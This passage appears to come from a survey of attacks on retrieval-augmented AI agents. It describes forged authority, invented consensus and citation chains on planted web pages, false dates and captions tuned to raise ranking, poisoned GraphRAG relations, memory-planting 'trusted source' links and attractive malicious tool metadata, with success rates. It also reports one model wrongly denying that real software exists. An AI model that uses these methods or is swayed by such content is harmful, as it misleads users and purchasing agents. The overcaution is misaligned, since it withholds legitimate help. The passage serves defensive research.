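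This seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's result that stronger claims flip more answers. Averaging may partly explain the difference. If a prestigious venue made a model more willing to accept claims, errors would rise on false claims and fall on true ones, so the average error rate over both could stay the same. The published comparison of tiers appears to be such an average. Each prompt also contained only one claim and one citation, so models did not have to choose between sources of different prestige. Schuster and colleagues had models settle a conflict between two sources, and all 13 tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation and the social media account with more followers. They also told the models those numbers. A model reading a citation has to recall how prestigious the journal is, whereas the strength of a claim like "verified" is clear from the word itself.

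Models do have some of this knowledge. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, tested how closely five open models' judgements of websites' authority matched PageRank, a measure of a site's standing based on the links it receives. With its best judging method, Qwen3-32B reached a rank correlation of 0.75 when it saw only domain names and 0.70 when it also saw text from the pages. In one setting, adding text cut the smaller Qwen3-8B's correlation from 0.67 to 0.29.

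That result is good for security because page text is the part an attacker can write most freely. In another test, with 120 yes-or-no questions, keeping only the documents that a model rated most authoritative made the answers more accurate. However, attackers had not tampered with those documents, and PageRank measures how well connected a site is, which is only loosely related to whether a given page is true.

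### SearchGEO: forged institutions and invented agreement

The experiments so far put a claim of authority directly in the prompt. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested what happens when the claim is on a web page that an agent finds. Their framework, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will use them. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

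The agents searched through a proxy, a program that stood between them and the search engine. It stored Google results for 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and returned up to ten results at a time. An agent's first search always received the stored list for the main question. In the attack runs, planted pages replaced either the first result or the first three. A later search could also return planted pages if it closely resembled a stored query. All other searches went to live Google and returned no planted pages. With six kinds of attack and a clean run for each question, each of the 13 models faced 308 cases. No agent recommended the attacker's product in any of the 572 clean runs.

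The table gives the average success rate over the 13 models and the highest rate for any one model.

| Attack | Planted pages | Average success | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a page | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden factual-sounding claim in a page | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search extract that the page does not support | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Invented consensus | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
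| Citation chain | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

For forged authority, the researchers invented an institutional study, a forum thread by a supposed expert or an article by a supposed practitioner. For invented consensus, they wrote three pages of different types, such as a review, a news story and a forum discussion, that praised the same product without referring to one another. For the citation chain, they wrote an authoritative-looking page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. This combined forged authority with apparent agreement, and on most models it worked at least as well as consensus alone. None of these pages contained instructions for the agent, so a filter for planted instructions would not have removed them.

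The choice of model made more difference than the choice of attack. Averaged over all six attacks, success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. The subject also mattered, as citation chains succeeded in 66% of cases on consumer technology and 18% on finance. In 15% of the cases where a citation chain did not win a recommendation, it still moved the answer towards the attacker's goal by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

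These figures generously assume that the attacker has already reached the top of the search results. Chen and colleagues did not measure how hard that is. But they denied the attacker some obvious advantages, such as pages on government or university domains, and the attacker had to promote fictional brands with no reputation. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the first drafts of the planted pages, judged the results and was one of the models tested. A limited check with pages rewritten by Claude-Opus-4.7 changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results.

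A single test of authority bias establishes little about a model's general resistance. Gemini-3.1-Pro was by far the most resistant model in Kumar and Chopra's trivia test, yet invented consensus succeeded against it 52.3% of the time when the questions were about fictional products. Prior knowledge probably explains the difference. A model that knows a country's capital can reject a note that contradicts it, but it has no prior knowledge of a fictional product against which to check a claim. Agents mostly use retrieval for questions that the model cannot answer from prior knowledge.

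GPT-5.4-mini failed in the same way when the subject was new enough. Chen and colleagues asked agents to recommend skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. They planted three consistent pages about an invented skill. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten scenarios and printed the command to install it. In a follow-up covering three skill ecosystems, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini had searched only 1.36 times per case on average, which suggests that it relied on training knowledge of established products, which it would have lacked for new skills.

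Claude-Sonnet-4.6 accepted none of the invented skills, but it was overcautious. Even without an attack, it wrongly denied in eight of the ten scenarios that OpenClaw or a suitable skill existed. It did not make this mistake in the smaller clean tests of another agent framework and of ordinary developer tools.

A defensive prompt helped somewhat. It told the agents to rank sources by quality, treat web content as potentially hostile and look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. However, invented consensus can satisfy the last instruction by supplying two or three sources that seem independent. Running the models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up lowered the success rate of forged authority on two models but raised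 it by 31.8 percentage points on Gemini-3-Flash, so testing a model alone may be a poor guide to how a product built on it will behave.

### Distinct voices and repeated ones

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini-3-Flash. Invented consensus succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time with one, two and three distinct pages supporting the product. Showing the same forged institution once, twice or three times made almost no difference. Placing the planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the list made no significant difference either.

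Counting the pages that support a claim makes sense only if the pages are independent. Suppose one approving page triples the odds that a claim is true. Three independent pages then multiply the odds by 3³ = 27, but three pages secretly written by the same author should still multiply them by only about 3. An attacker who invents consensus is trying to make the agent use the larger number when the smaller one is correct. A memory system that raises an item's trust level whenever other items agree with it would make the same mistake in its labels.

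Other models do respond to plain repetition, and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it. Schuster and colleagues gave models a table from a government agency and a conflicting one from a social media account, then measured how much the answer probabilities shifted when they added support for the social media table. A second copy of that table from a different account shifted them by 34 percentage points on average. A second copy from the same account shifted them by 30, enough to reverse the original preference for the government table in all 13 models. Listing both accounts as sources of a single table shifted them by only 6 points.

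The set-ups may explain the disagreement. Schuster and colleagues forced a choice between two equally plausible answers about fictional people and places, so a second copy was the only other basis for choosing. In SearchGEO, the copies competed with at least seven genuine results, and the agent wrote an open-ended answer. SearchGEO tested repetition on only one model, so a developer should not assume that duplicates are harmless. Software can delete exact copies before the model sees them, but copies in different words are harder to catch. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore their original preferences. Giving the small Gemma-3-4B extra training and a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

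### Whether a tool result outranks plain text

An item can also seem authoritative because of how it reaches the model. A tool result, such as the answer to a database query, arrives in its own type of message with record numbers and field names, so it looks like a retrieved fact even when the record holds a guess. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain, and Bronder planted a wrong code in different parts of the conversation.

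In the first study, the model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it came from an earlier statement by the assistant. A replication four days later gave 7 of 24 against 0 of 24. Tool results had no such advantage in the third study, where Bronder made the comparison fairer. The user announced two records in advance, and one appeared as a tool result and the other as ordinary text in the same message. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials from the tool result and in all 60 from the plain text. The deciding factor seems to have been whether the task presented the record as something to use.

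Bronder also tested a warning by adding ten metadata fields to the tool result in one version of the first study, including a status of "unchecked". The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. It used a correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. In this small test, the warning reduced the use of true records without reducing the use of false ones. Because Bronder added all the fields at once, the effect of any one of them is unknown.

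The task was artificial and the model could not tell that a code was wrong, so it may have adopted the code simply to comply with the exercise. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code. The tool gave the model better evidence than the way a code was presented. However, it was free and always right, and checks on real information, such as a supplier's bank details, seldom are.

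### "Trusted source" links and assistant memory

Companies are already trying to plant claims of authority in deployed assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and some were in health and finance. Ready-made software for adding the links to a website was freely available.

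The method relies on a button that offers to summarise a page with AI, and the page itself can be entirely accurate. The button's link opens the user's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may treat the company's claim about itself as the user's preference in every later conversation.

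This defeats a trust label based only on the channel, like the one in Karunanidhi's memory system. A prompt from one of these links arrives as a user message and would get a high trust level, even though the company wrote it. After one click by an employee, a purchasing agent could start treating a supplier as "trusted". Microsoft also warns that once an assistant treats a site as authoritative, it may extend that trust to strangers' comments or forum posts there.

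The 50 prompts are evidence of attempts, but Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The email sample also cannot show how common the links are across the web. Microsoft did not publish how many people clicked, how often the assistant saved the request, or whether its later recommendations changed, all of which would be needed to estimate the harm.

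## Dates, tags and captions: descriptive fields that change ranking

Descriptive metadata, such as a title, date, caption or set of tags, records what an item is about or when it was made. These fields help determine whether an agent retrieves the item, though they don't indicate whether it is reliable. A "verified" note or a forged institution can mislead the agent only if the agent retrieves the item it is attached to.

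Descriptive fields can affect ranking in two ways besides becoming part of an item's vector. A keyword search such as BM25 can count words in a tag just as it counts words in the body. BM25 scores items by how often they contain the question's words and how rare those words are in other items. A language model can also read the fields while it reorders the first results, a step called reranking. A false caption or date works by making an item look like a better match, whereas a category filter can exclude the item and a trust weight can lower its score.

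### Invented dates in a reranked list

Search engines often rank pages higher if they look recently updated, and a publisher can reset a page's "last updated" date by correcting a typo. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models also favor recent dates when they rerank search results. For each of 129 questions, a keyword search found 100 passages, and seven models reranked them in overlapping groups of ten. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the models rank the list again. The passage in 100th place was dated 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on up to 1926 for the passage in first place.

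Every model's top results became newer. The average date moved forward by 0.3 to 1.25 years in the top 50 and by 0.8 to 4.8 years in the top ten. Llama-3-8B shifted most, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B shifted least. One passage moved 95 places.

The design makes these shifts hard to interpret. Neighbouring passages were dated a year apart, so fully reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer on average, and even the largest average shift was a small fraction of that. The oldest dates also started at the top, so any reshuffling that brings a lower passage into the top ten makes the top ten newer on average, even if the model ignores the dates and the reshuffling comes only from changing the prompt. Fang and colleagues did not rerank the lists with a neutral prefix, which would have shown how much reshuffling to expect.

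They also ran a more direct test on four open models, using pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. After a model chose one passage, the researchers dated it 1980 and the other 2025. The models reversed between 9% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 25% (Llama-3-8B) of their choices. This test had no neutral version either, and choices between equally relevant passages may be easy to reverse.

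Swapping labels between two items, as Song and colleagues did with web addresses, avoids the problem. *The Silent Judge* (2025) swapped the labels "new (2025)" and "old (1950)" between two responses a model was comparing. On one set of responses, this shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%, both towards the response labelled new. The models' written justifications never mentioned the labels, so a developer who read them would not have found the cause.

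### Matching the date in the question

All of these models are now old. The newest evidence comes from a test of answering rather than ranking, in which models did not always favor the most recent date. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, each labeled with the time it was saved and a collection date (the day software fetched the copy). Only the save time shows which text is more current, since fetching an old page today does not update it.

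One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. His team was the Columbus Blue Jackets in a revision from 2024 and the Boston Bruins in one from July 2025. In one version of the prompt, the newer revision had a collection date of 16 July and the older one 17 July. In the other, the researchers swapped only these collection dates.

Putting the question's date on the older revision of a page lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points in a test on 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. Outdated answers increased by almost as much as correct answers decreased.

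The models seem to have treated a collection date on or near the day a question concerned as a sign of relevance. They did not consistently prefer the later or the earlier date. They favored the older revision when it had the earlier date, but when the researchers used the question's date and the day before it, giving the question's date to the older revision still lowered accuracy by 29 to 40 points. When both dates were months after the day in question, swapping them changed accuracy by about 6 points at most. An attacker who can guess which day a question will concern may therefore gain more by using that date than today's.

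An instruction not to select by collection date hardly helped, and losses on a smaller set of pages remained between 38 and 51 points. Two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points on 128 pages. Reasoning before answering may explain part of this difference, since it cut Qwen3.5's loss from 30 points to 11. However, Nemotron-3-Nano lost 52 points even though it also reasons first.

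### Rules that prefer the latest source

Some systems build a preference for newer items into their software. When documents conflict because they describe different periods, *ConflictRAG* (2026) ranks them by date, latest first. It takes the dates from metadata or has a language model extract them from the text. With such a rule, a forged date can work even if the model would have ignored it.

Deployed answer engines also tend to cite newer pages than ordinary search returns. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the car-related pages the engines cited had a median age of 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google. These figures cover only pages whose dates the researchers could extract, and they do not show that the dates caused the difference.

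It makes sense to prefer recent documents, because even genuine documents that were correct when written can later mislead a model. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law or software had changed, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine. On medical questions that the models had answered correctly without retrieval, a single outdated document made Qwen2.5-7B answer wrongly 37% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 30% of the time.

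The researchers then built a reranker that combined relevance with recency and gave it one current and two outdated documents per question. With accurate dates, it reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make the reranker favour outdated documents. When the header of an outdated document falsely called it the "most current" documentation, Qwen's error rate rose from 36% to 60%. Llama's rose from 30% to 34%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

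Preferring the latest source is risky for the purchasing agent even if every date is correct, because a fraudulent email about new bank details will nearly always be newer than the genuine contract it contradicts.

A publication date also doesn't show whether an item still applies. Ahmed and colleagues gave models an old recommendation and changed only the stated date of the question, from before the recommendation lapsed to after. Two large models switched to the current answer in 6 and 7 of 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50. Dates had much larger effects in Oh and colleagues' test, probably because their models could use the dates to choose between two competing texts, while Ahmed's had to work out from a date that a single text had expired. A field that records when an item stops applying would be more useful than a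 publication date, but it would also give more power to an attacker who could write it.

A publication date can mislead even when nobody has falsified it, because web pages often keep their original date after someone adds newer material. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that must not see anything written after a cutoff date. Its filter therefore prompts a language model to look for later events in the text and not to rely on the publication date alone. This works against outdated dates, but an attacker who writes the page controls the text as well.

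### False captions on unaltered images

Captions give an attacker more control, because they can contain both the words that a search looks for and the false answer. The attack in *Hidden in the Metadata* targets systems that search collections of images with captions, alternative text or tags. Such a system turns the question, the image and the metadata into vectors *q*, *i* and *m*, and scores each item by

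score = α (*q* · *i*) + (1 − α) (*q* · *m*),

where each product measures similarity and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the image. The attacker cannot change the image, so *i* is fixed, but can still raise the score by writing a caption whose vector lies closer to the question's.

Suppose the purchasing agent searches a catalogue for waterproof work gloves, keeps the top five listings and uses α = 0.5. Seller F offers ordinary gloves and describes them honestly.

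| Listing | Image similarity | Caption similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| F, honest caption | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| F, false caption | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

With the honest caption, F comes sixth and the agent never sees it. Changing only the caption, so that it falsely describes the gloves as waterproof, raises F's score to 0.50, which puts it in fifth place and pushes E out. If the system used α = 0.8, the same false caption would leave F in sixth place, and F would need a caption similarity above 0.98 to enter the top five. But a high α also discards useful information from honest captions, such as whether a glove is waterproof, which a photograph may not show.

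Because a system might reject captions that do not fit their images, the attack looks for a caption that maximizes *q* · *m* while keeping *i* · *m* above a set threshold. A language model writes many candidates containing the false claim. Software then discards those that fit the image too poorly and keeps the remaining one closest to the question.

They added one such caption per question to two collections, MMQA (230 questions) and WebQA (2,511 questions), and tested four retrievers with two answering models. The table gives results for one of the answering models, LLaVA.

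| Collection | Retriever | False caption retrieved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | CLIP | 40.4% | 59.6% | 41.3% |
| MMQA | FLAVA | 38.3% | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| MMQA | OpenCLIP | 43.5% | 59.1% | 38.7% |
| MMQA | SigLIP | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.3% |
| WebQA | CLIP | 89.1% | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| WebQA | FLAVA | 89.1% | 39.1% | 7.9% |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 94.1% | 39.4% | 6.3% |
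| WebQA | SigLIP | 11.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

The system retrieved two items per question on WebQA but only one on MMQA, which may partly explain the difference between the collections. SigLIP found the right image only about 15% of the time even without an attack, so we can learn little from its results about a good retriever. CLIP's results on WebQA are more worrying, because it still retrieved a correct item for 53% of questions under attack, down from 66%, yet accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. LLaVA must therefore have answered many questions wrongly even when it had a correct item.

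The highest attack success rate in the study, about 92%, is less reliable than these losses of accuracy. The researchers counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the false caption. With CLIP and the other answering model on MMQA, this gave a success rate of 50%, although the system retrieved the false caption for only 40% of questions. Some matches presumably had other causes, such as a short answer that happened to occur in the caption.

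Neither of the defences they tested worked. Rewording the question made little difference because the captions matched its meaning, not just its exact words. Checking whether captions fitted their images also failed. By design, false captions were about as similar to the images as genuine ones, so any threshold strict enough to remove most of them would also have removed many genuine captions. A more basic weakness is that the check only measures whether a caption and an image concern the same subject. A caption can describe the right pair of gloves and still be wrong about whether they are waterproof.

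### Tags that demote films but rarely promote them

An attacker who can change only a few tags, and does not know what users will ask for, has a harder task. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) altered tags in a film recommender with 365 users and 3,079 films. The system turned each film's text into a vector, averaged the vectors of the films a user had rated, and recommended films close to that average. The attacker tried to promote obscure films and demote popular ones by changing one, three or five tags per film, leaving titles and genres unchanged.

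To choose a tag *t* for film *i*, the attack multiplied two numbers:

log [ *P*(*t* | target group) / *P*(*t* | original group) ] × *s*(*t*, *i*).

The first is high when a tag is common among films of the opposite popularity and rare among films like the one under attack. The second, *s*, is the similarity between the tag and the film, which keeps the new tag plausible. The candidate tags came from films similar to the attacked film in one version, and from a single pool shared by all films in the other.

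Tags chosen from similar films demoted popular films, though often only slightly. The hit rate for popular films, or how often recommendations matched users' recorded choices, fell from 32.3% to 30.2% with one changed tag and to 28.1% with five. The researchers also tried adding film descriptions written by a language model, partly as a defence, because about 70% of films had no tags. Changing one tag then had a larger effect, reducing the hit rate for popular films from 37.5% to 19.8%.

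The attack failed to promote obscure films, whose hit rate fell from 9.1% to 4.5%. That drop may represent only a few recommendations, so it is weak evidence that the attack harmed these films, but there is no sign that it helped them. Tags from the shared pool were meant to lower the hit rate for popular films but raised it to as much as 43.8%. One possible reason is that giving many films the same tags makes them resemble one another, and therefore resemble profiles built largely from popular films.

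The contrast with the caption attack suggests that it matters a great deal whether the attacker knows the question. A caption written for one question has to match only a single known vector, whereas a tag meant to make a film popular has to bring the film closer to hundreds of different profiles, even though the tag is a small part of the text that the system embeds. Sellers on a shopping site are often in the easier position, because they can guess likely searches, such as "waterproof gloves".

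### Imitation metadata in the text

An attacker without access to any metadata field can imitate one in the document's text. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split a false claim between two documents so that neither stated it alone. Each document opened with a subject line containing the target question and closed with a list of keyword tags. Both documents were among the ten passages retrieved in 95% to 100% of cases, across three retrievers and three collections. Those rates are for the complete documents, so they do not show how much the imitation fields contributed.

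The method suits systems that prepend genuine metadata fields to each chunk before embedding it, because the vector does not distinguish a subject line written by the document's author from one added by the system.

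## Category placement: filters, graph groupings and skill catalogues

A category filter, unlike a false caption, can keep an item out of the ranking altogether. Often a software router sets the filter by reading the question and picking the categories to search.

A filtered search returns the *k* highest-scoring documents from the set

{ *d* : *c*(*d*) ∈ *C*(*Q*) },

where *c*(*d*) is the category of document *d* and *C*(*Q*) is the set of categories searched for question *Q*.

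### Forty rivals instead of 10,000

Suppose the purchasing agent's firm keeps 10,000 documents, 40 of them under "supplier payments". The agent needs a roofing supplier's account number, so it searches that category and keeps the top five results. The contract with the correct number is the best match in the whole store, but somebody filed it under "building maintenance". A thief has added an email with a false number to the payments category. Sixty documents match the question better than the email does, but only three of them are in that category, so the agent retrieves the email and misses the contract.

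| Document | Similarity | Place without the filter | Place with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the correct number, misfiled | 0.86 | 1st | Excluded |
| Email with the false number | 0.71 | 61st | 4th |

The filter excludes documents outside the category however high they score, so no change to the contract's wording would return it to the results. If the category were only a ranking signal that added 0.10 to documents filed under "supplier payments", the email's score would rise to 0.81 and the contract would still rank above it.

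The filter cuts the number of documents competing with the thief's email from 10,000 to 40, but the advantage is usually much less than 250-fold because most of the excluded documents would have ranked below the email anyway. The filter helps the thief by removing the 57 better matches that lay outside the category. If all 60 better matches had been inside, it would have made no difference. Small categories are the most exposed. If a category has only four genuine documents, a search that keeps five results will also return a document the thief adds there.

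The thief only has to influence the category of their own document to place the email, but would need access to the database to move the contract. An honest filing mistake has the same effect as moving the contract deliberately.

### Authors, curators and classifiers

An item's category can come from its author, a curator, or a model that classifies items as they arrive.

Authors know their material best, but they may misunderstand the headings or choose too many of them. A dishonest author can pick whichever heading has the most searches or the least competition. If the system filters on the author's choice without checking it, that choice is as easy to forge as any in-band label, even if the system stores it in a separate field.

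A curator can compare each item with a written definition of the category, but curators make mistakes, and an author may change an item after the curator has filed it. The number of items is also a problem. Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public catalogue of skills for the OpenClaw assistant, in *After the Party*. Of the listings public in June 2026, 26,229 dated from March alone. At two minutes each, one person would need about 870 hours to file them by hand.

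A model can keep up with that volume, and the author has no direct access to the field it fills in. However, the model chooses the category from text the author wrote, so an attacker who can only write content may be able to influence an out-of-band category by adding the vocabulary of the desired heading.

Models also make ordinary errors. *Toward a Safer Web* (Aldahoul and Zaki, 2025) measured these in a system that checks text against a database of 5,000 known false headlines. GPT-4o-mini assigned each headline to one of ten topics. The model also assigned each incoming text to every topic that seemed to apply, and the system searched only those parts of the database. The incoming texts were headlines the researchers had disguised as multiple-choice questions, long articles to summarise or passages to translate.

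Routing made the search 3 to 8 times faster on average, depending on the disguise, and 2.2 to 3.6 times faster at the median. The chosen topics included the matching headline's topic for 91% of the summarisation texts and 89% to 90% of the translations, but only 78% of the multiple-choice questions. Aldahoul and Zaki suggest that answer options from several subjects made these questions harder to classify. The multiple-choice questions also had the largest speed-up, perhaps because the model chose fewer topics for them, which would shorten the search but make it easier to miss the right topic.

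A routing error is serious in this system because the database contains only falsehoods, so the system treats any text without a match as true. Without routing, it caught 97% of the false headlines disguised as multiple-choice questions. That would fall to roughly 76% if every misrouted question missed its match, although some might still match a similar headline under another topic. A second, unfiltered search would recover the misfiled items but use up the time that routing had saved.

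These errors occurred without any attack on how documents were filed. None of the attack studies covered in this section altered only the category field, and a limited search of arXiv found no others that did. This may be because researchers usually attack by adding text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes the document store as particularly exposed and notes that attackers can carry out many attacks by injecting documents. With a strict filter, the effect of a wrong category follows from the filter's definition, so it hardly needs an experiment. It is not known how often an attacker can get a document into a chosen category, or how often the router then searches there. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on the relations used to form automatic groupings and on the descriptions in tool catalogues.

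### Groupings built from the text

Some systems derive their groups from the documents themselves. In GraphRAG, a method developed at Microsoft, a language model reads each chunk and extracts entities, such as companies and products, and the relations between them. One relation might link a supplier to its bank account. The software merges the results into one graph and divides it into communities, or clusters of closely connected entities. A language model then summarizes each community.

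GraphRAG can search this graph in two ways. Global search ranks the communities by how relevant their summaries are to the question. Local search, as described in *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts with the entities whose descriptions best match the question. It then collects their relations, putting those that join two selected entities first and favouring entities with many connections. Finally, it adds the summaries of the communities that contain the most selected entities.

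A community resembles a category, but in local search it works more like a ranking signal than a filter, because a fact can also reach the model through its entity or relation. No author or curator assigns the community, and anyone who can add or edit source text may be able to change it.

The grouping gives some protection against simple attacks. Liang and colleagues planted PoisonedRAG texts, which state a false answer next to the target question. For one set of questions, the attack success rate was 88% on plain RAG and 58% on GraphRAG. For another, it was 97% and 68%. The extraction model sometimes dropped the false claim, particularly when it processed true and false versions together. False entities that entered the graph had few connections, so they ranked low.

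#### Planting relations with GragPoison

Liang and colleagues then designed the GragPoison attack to overcome both obstacles. It targets relations that several questions share. For example, questions about how to detect and how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware both depend on the technique Stuxnet uses. The attacker has a language model infer such relations from the questions, then selects a small set of relations that covers all the questions. For each relation, the attacker plants text that names a different technique and presents it as a recent replacement for the real one. Further texts connect the false technique to supporting entities, which raises its rank and places more of the relevant entities in its community.

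When GPT-4o wrote the planted text, GragPoison succeeded on 76% to 96% of questions across four subject areas, compared with 58% to 68% for PoisonedRAG. Each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, so the attack needed less text per question. However, the success rate counts any wrong answer, which may include questions GraphRAG would have got wrong without an attack.

In a version of the test where the attacker knew the graph, using three supporting entities per false relation instead of none raised the success rate by 40% to 60%. This is evidence that position in the graph matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the grouping, because the same texts changed both the number of connections and the makeup of the communities.

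#### Editing a few words

An attacker may be able to edit a trusted document instead of adding a new one. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, tested two such attacks on a novel and several long Wikipedia articles, with 20 to 30 questions per document.

Their targeted attack looks for a community where a small edit will have a large effect. It scores each community that contains the entity in question by

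*V* = (1 + *D*)(1 + *C*) / log(1 + *L*),

where *D* is how many connections the entity has within the community, *C* is how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities there, and *L* is the length of the community's summary. A high score means that the entity is central and there is little other text to outweigh the edit. A language model then rewrites a few passages about the entity and its neighbours.

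The attack produced the intended false answer for 91% of questions on average. The success rate was 56% with one rewritten passage, 81% with two and 91% with three. The "few words" in the title refers to the best case, 48 changed words in a text of 94,496. The average was 155 words for that text and more than 300 for the other two. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot see the graph, but the formula requires measurements from it. An attacker would presumably have to build a copy from the same documents and hope that it resembled the real one.

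The second attack is meant to make the graph worse for every question. GraphRAG has to recognise that "the company", "it" and a full company name can all refer to one entity. The attacker makes such references slightly vaguer, so that the software creates several entities instead of one. Facts that belong together are then filed under different entities, and GraphRAG may find only some of the facts needed to answer a question.

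Changing 60 words in a 134,072-word article reduced the answer accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG from 95% to 50%. A comparison attack that replaced words with synonyms reduced it only to 85%. The graph shrank only slightly, from 347 entities to 327, but just 28% of the original relations survived. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation, because a language model can extract different relations from the same text on different runs. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of damage, but the test had so few questions that it amounts to only about 9 to 14 more wrong answers.

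#### Forged histories and larger communities

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted new text that was closely tied to existing facts. Their attacker invents a sequence of events that leads from the true answer to the false one, which is given a later date. The true answer connects the planted text to the right part of the graph, and the dates make the false answer look current.

The table gives the average success rate over three sets of questions. An attack succeeds if the output supports the attacker's chosen answer. In the "linked" version, the attacker also forges relations between planted texts aimed at different questions, so that the texts form a larger community.

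| System and search mode | Separate texts | Linked texts |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| GraphRAG, global | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| LightRAG, local | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| LightRAG, global | 50.3% | 52.1% |

Global search was harder to attack. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of planted text, which rarely dominates the summary of a whole community. A community summary can therefore dilute a false statement that would have ranked well on its own.

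The linked version comes closest to testing an attack on the grouping, and it added less than two percentage points in every row. The researchers did not report how the communities changed, so the links may have failed to create the intended large group. Even so, most of KEPo's effect clearly came from its forged relations and dates.

The same study also tested GragPoison and found an average success rate of 54% in GraphRAG's local search, well below the results that Liang and colleagues reported. Two of its three question sets differed from theirs, and it counted an attack as successful only if the answer supported the attacker's target.

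### Tool and skill catalogues

Agents also retrieve tools and skills. A catalogue search produces a shortlist based on each entry's name, description and sometimes full documentation, and the agent picks from that shortlist. An entry's author usually writes all of this text, so a misleading description can both get the entry onto the shortlist and lead the agent to choose it.

#### Making a tool attractive

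Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, studied the agent's choice among tools that it already had. A language model wrote several versions of a malicious tool's name, description and list of parameters. The researchers measured how often an agent selected each version, kept the best ones and had the model improve them. They ranked each new version by

*V* = *p* + λ(*p* − *p*₀),

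where *p* is its selection rate, *p*₀ is the rate of the version it came from, and λ sets how much weight improvement receives. The metadata contained no instructions to the agent.

The results depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the agent's field of work and the other tools available to it.

| Model | Success when the attacker knew the field and tools | Success when the attacker did not |
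|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The 81% to 95% success rate in the study's summary is therefore for the better-informed attacker. A catalogue that sorts tools by field would give an attacker some of this information, since it lists rival tools and their descriptions under one heading. Even without an elaborate search, an attacker who knew the field and tools succeeded 72% to 90% of the time with metadata written from a single prompt.

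A defensive prompt instructing the agents to reject tools with suspicious metadata reduced the informed attacker's success rate by less than 7 percentage points and the uninformed attacker's by 6 to 22 points. When a tool's description fits the task, agents following such a prompt have little reason to reject it.

#### Skill files in a registry

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, examined both the shortlist and the final choice. They took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the 20 top-listed in each of five categories, and changed only SKILL.md, the file that describes a skill and tells the agent how to use it.

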